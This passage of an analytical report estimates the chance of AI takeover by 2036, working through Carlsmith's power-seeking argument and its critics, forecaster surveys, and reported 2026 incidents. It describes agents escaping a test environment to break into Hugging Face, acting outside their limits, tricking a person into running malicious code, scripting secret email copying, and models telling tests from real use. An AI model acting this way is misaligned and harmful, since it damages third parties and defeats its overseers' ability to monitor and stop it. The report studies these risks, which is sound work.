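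A survey at OpenAI points to a smaller effect. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40 percent of their team's staff. If 60 percent of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive:

1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7

This reading is rough because losing colleagues does harm beyond the lost hours, and the two companies may use agents of different quality. But it is hard to reconcile with a factor of twelve.

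Kwa (2026) reaches a figure between these from the amount of code merged by Anthropic's staff, which was eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

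The effect also varies by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. The tasks that AI does worst may increasingly limit the speed of the whole process.

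Anthropic told prospective investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. Even so, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low.

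### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Faster research leads to runaway progress only if each improvement in AI causes a further improvement at least as large. Suppose that an improvement worth one year of ordinary progress lets AI produce an extra half-year's worth, which then produces an extra quarter, and so on. The extra progress adds up to one year and then stops:

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

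If each improvement instead led to another that was 1.2 times as large, the gains would keep growing until something else, such as computing power, limited them.

The published evidence does not show that AI research has crossed this line. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and contributes less through fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more. McCandlish, summarising METR's conclusions, says that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. A company could also double its pace once and then get no faster, if ideas became harder to find as quickly as AI improved.

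Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar extrapolation but concedes that METR's estimates could be wrong or that research could run into bottlenecks. He also notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Greenblatt, an informed forecaster, thus underestimated the speed of AI research, but he might still be right about what happens next.

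Computing power is the most likely limit. In Cotra's model, a hundred times as much labour makes software progress only ten times as fast if researchers have no additional chips for experiments. AI can write code in minutes, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. Alexander expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 that could slow progress more than he assumes. He says nobody knows whether self-improvement would fizzle out or "go vertical" when researchers have far more talent than computing power.

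METR found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data within the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Even if it is right, 12 months is only a small part of the period to 2036.

AI capable of taking control could exist by 2036 without runaway self-improvement. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than 100,000-fold in ten years. For people who trust this trend, self-improvement mainly affects how early in the decade such AI arrives. It matters most to people who, like LeCun, think AI needs new methods first.

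### From AGI to AI that people cannot stop

An AI that can do most office jobs may still be unable to take over the world. Alexander defines a later stage, the "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate humanity. To survive without people, the AI would also need a way to keep power stations and data centres running. He estimates how long after AGI the point of no return and three related changes would come.

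| Change after AGI | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|
| AI is smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years |
| AI does at least half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years |
| AI with its own labs and factories could make a century's technological progress in a year | 2 years | 10 years |
| People can no longer stop AI | 3 years | 10 years |

Alexander expects the last change to require either widely used AI that is at least superhuman, or a far more powerful superintelligence that may not need to be as widely used in the economy. He calls his numbers for this change a "hand-wavey" combination of his other numbers.

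Self-improvement would shorten the wait by making AI more intelligent sooner. How fast AI spreads is a separate question. Personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them, but Alexander expects AI to spread faster because it can do much of the installation and training itself. Regulation is his main reason to expect delay, but he points out that it delayed even Waymo's self-driving taxis by only about five years.

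Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect adoption to take decades. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, expect much faster adoption. They give a 60 percent chance that factories will have made over a billion general-purpose robots by the end of 2035, and a 75 percent chance that by then AI will fully operate a company worth $100 billion. That many robots could do much of the physical work that an AI would otherwise need people to do.

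AI could also pass the point of no return before companies adopt it. Alexander thinks the easiest route is superhuman persuasion, because an AI that could talk people out of stopping it would not need robots or superhuman ability in every other field. Anyone who finds this plausible should expect a shorter gap between AGI and AI capable of a takeover.

### A ten-year estimate from Alexander's figures

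Alexander has not published a ten-year estimate, but his figures are detailed enough to calculate one. He gives AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He gives the gap between AGI and the point of no return a 25 percent chance of lasting less than 3 years, 50 percent less than 10 and 75 percent less than 50.

The calculation assumes that the length of the gap does not depend on when AGI arrives, and spreads the probability evenly between the dates he gives. For example, if AGI arrived at the end of 2027, there would be nine years left before the end of 2036. Nine years is six-sevenths of the way from 3 to 10, so the chance that the gap is over by then is

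25% + 6/7 × 25% ≈ 46%

The table does the same for every possible arrival date and averages the results within each period.

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Average chance that the gap ends by the end of 2036 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 49% | 12.2% |
| 2028 to 2034 | 25% | 34% | 8.4% |
| 2035 or 2036 | 4.5% | 8% | 0.4% |
| Later or never | 45.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 21% |

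AI thus has about a one in five chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2036. Alexander puts the chance that the first AIs to pass it want to eliminate humanity at 20 percent, so

21% × 20% ≈ 4%

This report calculated the 4 percent from his figures. It counts it as a takeover if people can no longer stop an AI that wants them gone, even if the AI has not acted by 2036. The estimate leaves out AIs that would take control but keep people alive, so his figures could support a somewhat higher one.

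Confidence in a short gap raises the estimate about as much as confidence in an early date for AGI. If the gap were equally likely to be any length up to three years, and everything else stayed the same, the chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2036 would rise from 21 to 51 percent, and the chance of takeover from 4 to 10 percent. Keeping Alexander's gap but assuming that AGI is certain to arrive at the end of 2027 would put the chance of takeover at about 9 percent.

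The 4 percent is probably too low because it assumes that the date of AGI and the gap are independent. Alexander gives self-improvement as a reason for both an early AGI and a short gap, so the two should tend to come together. In the extreme case where the earliest AGI always comes with the shortest gap, the chance of passing the point of no return by the end of 2036 is 36 percent, and the chance of takeover is 7 percent.

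Alexander's dates assume no nuclear war and no international pause in AI research, and allowing for a pause lowers the estimate. He gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China agree on a well-designed pause before AI passes the point of no return. If such a pause always prevented a takeover by 2036, the estimate would fall to 60 percent of 4.2 percent, or about 2.5 percent. The reduction should be smaller, because he thinks a pause is more likely if AGI takes longer to arrive, and in those cases the risk before 2036 is already lower.

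Alexander's figures give a much higher number if one drops the deadline. If the first AIs to pass the point of no return do not eliminate humanity, he sees a 30 percent chance that something else permanently limits its potential, such as partly misaligned AI, an abhorrent regime that controls the AI, or a war on the way to superintelligence. The chance of a permanently bad outcome is then

20% + 80% × 30% = 44%

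Alexander gives his p(doom) as 20 percent, which apparently leaves out most of these other outcomes. The same beliefs can therefore appear in print as 4, 20 or 44 percent.

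## Whether such AI would seek control and could be stopped

Alexander gives a single estimate, 20 percent, for the chance that the first AIs people cannot stop would want to eliminate humanity. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to break such a judgement into steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated a probability of about 5 percent that power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The later steps of his calculation are also useful for a ten-year estimate because they concern what happens once capable AI exists.

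### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people. He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

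| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | AI may progress more slowly than he expects |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of narrower systems may do most of the work just as well |
| Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way, and tests should reveal many problems |
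| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller failures should come first, and companies have strong reasons to avoid such losses |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | People may manage to respond after so much damage |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | AI might create a good future anyway |

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5%

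Carlsmith uses an analogy to defend the third and fourth steps, explaining why people might release an AI that would turn on its users even though nobody wants to. In it, scientists have bred chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans, which will design vaccines or win elections in exchange for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees don't care about people, and would take power if that got them more food. Even people who suspected this would find it hard to keep the chimpanzees in the laboratory during a pandemic, and those who kept them there would lose to competitors who released them.

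Testing may not solve the problem either. Like Turner, Carlsmith worries that an AI may behave well only during testing. Even an honest one may behave differently in situations its developers never tried. Carlsmith also thinks the number of developers matters. If twenty companies can build such systems and nineteen are careful, the twentieth may still cause a disaster.

These steps fit roughly into the three factors of a takeover estimate. The first two concern whether anyone builds capable AI, the next two whether it seeks control, and the fifth whether it succeeds. The sixth drops out, because a takeover does not have to be a catastrophe. Carlsmith's numbers then become

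52% × 26% × 40% ≈ 5.4%

The fit is imperfect because an AI that has done a trillion dollars of damage has already had some success. But the last two factors multiply to about 10 percent, and a reader can apply this part of the estimate to 2036. Someone who otherwise agrees with Carlsmith would put the chance of takeover at about 10 percent if they were sure that companies will be using APS systems well before then, or at about 6 percent if they thought that was 60 percent likely.

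Carlsmith raised his total to over 10 percent in May 2022, and he no longer fully endorses the original numbers. If his estimates for the first two steps had stayed the same, the combined probability of the remaining steps would have had to rise from about 10 percent to at least 19 percent. He was never confident in the original total of 5 percent. The low and high values he considered for each step gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

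He also had two more general reasons to think his estimate could be too high. The argument describes a very specific way for the future to go, and predictions of that type are usually wrong. Also, most of the people he talks to about AI are worried about it, which may have influenced him in ways he can't correct for.

### Whether multiplying steps gives too low an answer

Nate Soares thinks that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate is far too low and that the method is partly to blame. In his reply, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he points out that people like to seem reasonably uncertain about each step of an argument. If they stay near 50 percent at every step, they end up with about 1.6 percent for a six-step argument and 12.5 percent for a three-step one, whatever the argument is about.

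Soares has two more specific complaints. The first is that the steps are correlated. If the world reaches the third or fourth step of a chain written down in advance, the reasoning behind the chain was probably good, and the remaining steps should become very likely. The second is that disaster can happen in ways the chain leaves out. For example, a company might accidentally release a dangerous system that did not look attractive to use.

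He adds that one can make survival look improbable in the same way. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone who gives these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent gets a 22.5 percent chance of survival.

Carlsmith replies that the last example assumes people need all three, when they might well survive with only two. He thinks only some outcomes really require many things to happen. One example is a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. The chance of that is tiny, and anyone who estimated it in one go would risk overlooking why. He recommends handling a correlation by finding its cause and making that a separate step, and suggests very fast AI progress and general institutional incompetence as possible causes. But he doubts that all the steps are correlated,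 because the difficulty of alignment has no obvious connection with how soon capable AI arrives.

In his report, he had already accepted part of the criticism, calling the result a lower bound and adding a percentage point or two for routes that do not fit the steps. He also tried a version with three steps, which again gave about 5 percent. This is weak evidence that the number of steps did not matter, because he knew his earlier answer when he chose the new probabilities.

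Judging by Soares's estimates, the method seems to matter much less than the beliefs that go into it. He gets 77 percent from the three-step version, with steps of 85, 95 and 95 percent, and 69 percent from the six-step version. That is a difference of 8 percentage points, whereas he and Carlsmith differ by more than 60 points on the same six steps. Giving a probability for each step at least shows where they disagree. Soares puts the third step at 90 percent and the fifth at 95, while Carlsmith puts both at 40.

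### What superforecasters made of the argument

Open Philanthropy also paid for a review by superforecasters, organised by the forecasting company Good Judgment. Each first judged the six steps independently, then they challenged one another's answers and gave their final estimates in May 2023. A dozen other people, mainly philosophers and AI researchers, had reviewed the report separately. They included Kokotajlo and the philosopher David Thorstad, whose answers are near opposite extremes.

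| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters (median) | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
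| Product of the steps | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps. They thought it more likely that capable AI would arrive and that safe AI would be harder to build than unsafe AI. Their numbers imply about a 10 percent chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, not far below Carlsmith's 14 percent. They differ much more on whether such a disaster would grow into full disempowerment, which Carlsmith gives a 40 percent chance and the superforecasters give 5 percent. Their overall estimate is therefore low mostly because they believe people would eventually stop the AI.

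The gap between 40 and 95 percent on the sixth step does not affect the chance of takeover. That step depends largely on how good or bad one thinks a world under AI control would be, and Carlsmith sees no special reason to defer to forecasters about ethics. He has not changed his overall view much, since he did not find their written arguments persuasive, but he did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

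In answer to supplementary questions, the superforecasters gave AGI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2070. If it did, they put the chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200 at 6 percent. This is much higher than their 1 percent estimate, but it covers 130 more years and assumes that AGI arrives.

The last two rows of the table bear on Soares's complaint. Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 1.5 times the product of his steps, and the superforecasters' is five times the product of theirs. Part of the superforecasters' gap arises because multiplying a group's medians does not give the median of its members' products. Still, people seem to reach lower numbers by multiplying than by judging the conclusion directly. A reader could reasonably raise a product like Carlsmith's by a factor of about two to allow for this. No such correction would reconcile the dozen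 reviewers, whose overall estimates range from Thorstad's one in five million to Soares's 77 percent or more, with a median of about 3 percent.

### Whether power would tempt an AI

Thorstad's 0.1 percent for the third step comes from his doubts about why an AI would seek power at all. The usual reason, which LeCun's critics give, is that power helps with almost any goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that even if power would be useful to an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent would seek it. More money would help him reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument for expecting a takeover has to show that AI would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that it would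 accept permanently disempowering humanity.

Misalignment alone does not show that an AI would seek control. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. Thorstad accepts that training sometimes produces strange goals. In one experiment, a program that earned points for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But such examples mostly come from very simple systems. Language models have learned from text about nearly every area of human life, and they usually understand what people mean. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

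The refusal is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that the model knows what people consider right. Carlsmith expects dangerous systems to know this too, since they could not pass tests otherwise. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would presumably also have said, if asked, that breaking into other people's computers is wrong. Stronger evidence would come from how a system acts when it is far into a difficult task and a forbidden shortcut would help.

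Other researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Turner, who now puts the chance that AI kills humanity at one in three, led the most influential attempt in 2021. It is based on the idea that most goals favour keeping one's options open. For example, an AI might have four possible outcomes, one of which is being switched off, and have to stay on to reach the other three. If it is equally likely to prefer any of the four, there is a 75 percent chance that it prefers one that requires staying on. With a hundred outcomes, the chance is 99 percent.

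Thorstad denies that such results establish the catastrophic claim. The simple example shows two of the difficulties: developers do not pick an AI's goals at random and can train it to accept being switched off, and wanting to stay on is very different from wanting to rule the world. The theorems make some resistance to being switched off less surprising, but they give no probability of takeover.

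Thorstad argues convincingly that the usual arguments don't justify Soares's near-certainty that AI would seek power. But his own estimate needs much more support than that, because an argument can fail to prove its conclusion and still leave it fairly likely. Someone who finds both sides' arguments incomplete has no reason to go as low as one in a thousand.

Carlsmith now thinks his report left a gap, because arguments like his rely heavily on the AI being able to take over easily and in many different ways. A less powerful AI would have to weigh attempting a takeover against its alternatives. If cooperating with people got it 30 percent of what ruling them would, and a failed attempt got it nothing, it should try only if it thought its chance of success was above 30 percent. Good security would then reduce the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. This deterrent would do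 little against an AI that was very likely to win, or one with goals so demanding that cooperation got it almost nothing.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best-documented case of AI acting against its developers' wishes outside a laboratory. OpenAI was testing experimental models on cybersecurity tasks when its agents left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Centrum.cz's Czech report *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* describes a legal complaint alleging that about 700 agents carried out some 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, and that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the consequences. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, which he calls a "significant loss of control" (Hindustan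 Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*).

A United Nations panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI. This is much broader than takeover, and the July attack could qualify for as long as it lasted. The *Singapore Consensus* defines loss of control more strictly, requiring that people have no clear way to regain it. The attack would not meet that definition, because OpenAI did regain control.

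The attack is evidence about the second factor, whether AI would seek control. Hundreds of agents worked together to gain access that nobody had given them, and they kept going when their task proved almost impossible. But they were working on a test that people had set them, as LeCun stresses, and the published accounts give no sign of a plan beyond it. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI blames an unusual combination of test conditions, very persistent models and the way the agents influenced one another. The lack of a deeper motive is only partly reassuring, because an AI might take over the world just to complete a task. The agents did not show the patience to behave well for months until an attempt to take control was likely to succeed.

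The evidence is mixed on the third factor, whether people could stop such an AI. People did stop the agents, and the damage was a tiny fraction of Carlsmith's trillion dollars. But the attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity inside its systems until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public. A company whose own monitoring detects an attack that late would struggle to stop an AI that was trying to hide.

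The July attack was one of many reported cases of agents misbehaving. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted to at least 80 cases in which its agents acted outside their limits, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour in agents from both companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that an agent in one of the institute's tests tried to trick a person into running malicious code. These counts mean little without the number of tasks that agents completed normally, and most of the episodes may be trivial. But so many episodes make it hard to argue that the July attack depended on one badly built test.

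People can also wrongly blame AI for failures. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation authority suffered outages in November, and the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigations instead pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

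OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra can support either side. Reuters reported in September that the company had dropped the model's planned October release after the model failed to stay reliably within its permitted limits in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). More than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had evidently still not solved the problem. But Carlsmith's argument requires misaligned systems that look good enough to release, and here the tests revealed the fault and the company gave up the release. The most worrying case is a model that has the same fault and passes the tests.

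### Evidence that present systems are under control

Most assessments of present models are reassuring. Anthropic rated the danger from its models as low in August, though with less confidence than before, and METR agreed about the July models. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published before the summer's incidents, concludes that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a lasting loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so good test results are less informative.

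These ratings are weak evidence about the risk in 2036, since even Hubinger considers the risk from present models low. They lower the estimate for the next year or so, but they would substantially lower a ten-year estimate only if they showed that models become safer as they become more capable, and Anthropic's declining confidence suggests that models do not.

Better evidence would be a record of developers finding faults and removing them for good. OpenAI has added ways to halt dangerous tasks and a team that responds to alarms at any hour. Its November safety report describes an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so it did no harm, and OpenAI found and disclosed the behaviour. However, OpenAI believes, without being certain, that the behaviour may come from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions,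 which would mean that correcting one failure produced another.

OpenAI will also give METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems so that they can look for such problems. Apollo will search for signs that models hide unwanted behaviour or sabotage their work. Inc. Russia notes that Apollo can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI may withhold material. The access could still eventually provide what forecasters lack most, an independent measurement of how often advanced models misbehave in situations that look unmonitored to them.

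Organisations that use AI can also make a takeover harder. Several American banks have reacted to the July attack by limiting what their own agents can access and how long they can run, and by preparing to operate without them (Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026)). One source said the attack had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. Measures like these would help against agents about as capable as today's. Against a much more capable AI, they may help mainly by leaving fewer important systems within its reach.

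### Whether warnings make people safer

Carlsmith and Soares disagreed about warning events years before there were any of this size. Carlsmith expected a good number before any trillion-dollar failure, which is one reason he did not put the fourth step higher than 65 percent. Soares expected few large ones. He thinks an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would need only slightly more ability to kill everyone, so progress would probably skip the stage in between.

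Soares also thinks that people would fail to act on a warning if they got one. His example is COVID, which cost the world trillions of dollars but did not lead to a ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, even though few people profit from that research. A ban on AI would face far richer opponents. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but countered that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were much smaller disasters and still made many countries turn away from nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, Carlsmith would expect research bans and even threats of war against countries that broke them. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but repeated that it is unlikely to happen first.

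The events of 2026 support Carlsmith on one point, since small warnings did come early. It is harder to say whether people are using them well. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models twice between July and late September. California's attorney general sued the company under the state's unfair competition law on 16 November, seeking a court order to change how it develops and tests its models. In the same months, however, METR found that AI development at Anthropic had accelerated. Hindustan Times complains that AI companies routinely call for a slower pace and never seem to follow through. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which did stop some of its work, but a pause of a few weeks at one company hardly changes when the industry reaches superintelligence.

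An incident should move a forecaster's estimate in two directions at once. It is evidence that AI is hard to control, and it makes people more careful. The following invented forecaster is 30 percent sure that alignment is very hard. In that case they put takeover at 40 percent, and otherwise at 5:

30% × 40% + 70% × 5% = 15.5%

An incident then occurs that was twice as likely to happen if alignment is very hard. This raises the probability that alignment is very hard from 30 to 46 percent, and the takeover estimate to about 21 percent. If governments and companies respond in a way that cuts the risk by a third, whether or not alignment is very hard, the estimate falls to 14 percent, slightly below where it started. If they cut the risk by only a tenth, it falls to 19 percent. Two people can therefore agree on what the agents did in July and still disagree about whether humanity is now safer.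 Someone who had fully expected both the incident and the response would have no reason to change their estimate.

Amodei thinks the next warning could be much larger. According to IBTimes UK, he wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of similar agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such an attack would come close to Carlsmith's fourth step, but it would not be a takeover in the sense used here, because people could still disconnect machines and rebuild. It would also test the superforecasters' belief that a disaster of this size has only a 5 percent chance of getting out of control.

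### How a slowdown changes a ten-year estimate

A slowdown affects estimates for 2036 more than estimates with a later date. Consider someone who thinks that AI capable of takeover is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2039, and that each arrival carries a 20 percent risk of a quick takeover. Seven of those ten years fall before the end of 2036, so the ten-year estimate is

70% × 20% = 14%

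A worldwide pause of three years moves the whole period to between 2033 and 2042, so only four of its years fall before the end of 2036. If nobody learns anything about alignment during the pause, the estimated risk by the end of 2036 still drops to 8 percent, but the risk by 2100 stays at 20 percent. If researchers use the time well, both numbers are lower. Jurkovic's estimate of 50 percent by 2030 assumes no substantial slowdown, so it doesn't account for such a pause.

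A pause by only some developers could raise the risk. Carlsmith points out that work on safety competes with work on capabilities, so the most powerful systems may end up with the least cautious companies. If the careful ones stopped and the others went on, capable AI might arrive only a year later but carry a 30 percent risk. The forecaster above would then get

60% × 30% = 18%

which is higher than without the pause. This is why agreements that cover everyone matter so much to these estimates, and why they depend on the United States and China above all. Axios reported in September that the two governments had agreed to a channel for AI incidents and to regular talks about superintelligence. The talks make a joint slowdown easier to arrange, but neither government has promised one. Someone who gave a worldwide three-year pause a 10 percent chance before the talks and gives it 20 percent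 now should lower a 14 percent estimate by only about half a percentage point.

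## How far these probabilities can be trusted

Anyone can check a weather service's 30 percent forecasts by counting how often it rains on the days that get one. Nobody can check a takeover estimate this way, because a takeover has never happened and would probably happen only once. Even waiting until the end of 2036 may settle less than one would expect. Suppose that no AI has taken over by then, that one forecaster had given takeover a 35 percent chance and another 1 percent, and that a reader had trusted both equally. The reader should now put the chance that the second forecaster had the better number at

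99% ÷ (99% + 65%) ≈ 60%

which is only slightly more than before. People therefore have to judge these forecasters by indirect evidence, such as how well they predict things that do get settled.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By September 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares these answers with the participants' forecasts. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group gave to results that AI later achieved.

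| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of these four results favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Together they would favour it by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but they mostly reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected.

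But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters had predicted. So one can't correct the forecasts by assuming that these forecasters always underestimate new technology.

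The AI results affect takeover estimates mainly through the first of the three factors, whether capable AI will exist in time. A superforecaster who gave a low estimate because AGI seemed far away now has a reason to raise it. That reason is much weaker if the estimate was low because the forecaster expected people to be able to stop a hostile AI, since a mathematics competition provides almost no evidence about that.

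Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. They did far better than a sample of the educated public, but the typical individual did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would also put the probability of takeover at zero, which would look accurate until a takeover happened. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a panel's median to one person's estimate on short-term questions.

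Participants' short-term accuracy did not show whose risk estimates to trust, though the institute had hoped it would. The more accurate participants gave neither consistently higher nor consistently lower estimates of the risks by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, had expected something like this. In a 2024 podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he explains that people who disagreed about the danger had made surprisingly similar short-term forecasts. Someone who expects a flat line and someone who expects an exponential curve may make almost the same predictions for the first few years.

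Results from other forecasting contests may support higher estimates. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that the forecasting group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus had both done well in competitions run by Scott Alexander, and both give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. He admits that the sample is very small and that he may have noticed the pattern because he is worried himself.

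More XPT questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent, so a yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would hardly distinguish the two groups.

### Eight weeks of argument

If forecasters disagreed only because they knew different facts, discussion should bring them closer together. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side in the XPT materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 did fall from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. But Karger thinks events in the news could explain some of this, and the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

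Some of the discussions were poor. Karger describes experts who based their forecasts on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and superforecasters who replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion. Several participants later complained that feedback took too long or that written comments were a bad way to discuss something so complicated.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group, and published the results in 2024. It recruited 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours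 on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
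| AI causes extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Even the small changes in the first two rows are weak evidence of persuasion, because many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their minds.

The participants also looked for questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it doesn't happen, a consistent sceptic's estimate should fall to

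(0.1% − 1% × 1%) ÷ 99% ≈ 0.09%

The sceptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the answer. For a typical pair of participants, the answer to one of the best questions would on average narrow a gap of more than 20 percentage points by only about one point.

An average like this can hide a large change in the unlikely case. The sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold if the event happened, and some people now consider a similar event much more likely than they did before. Jurkovic, for example, gives a 25 percent chance that by July 2027 there will be public reports of an advanced AI having copied itself out of its developer's control.

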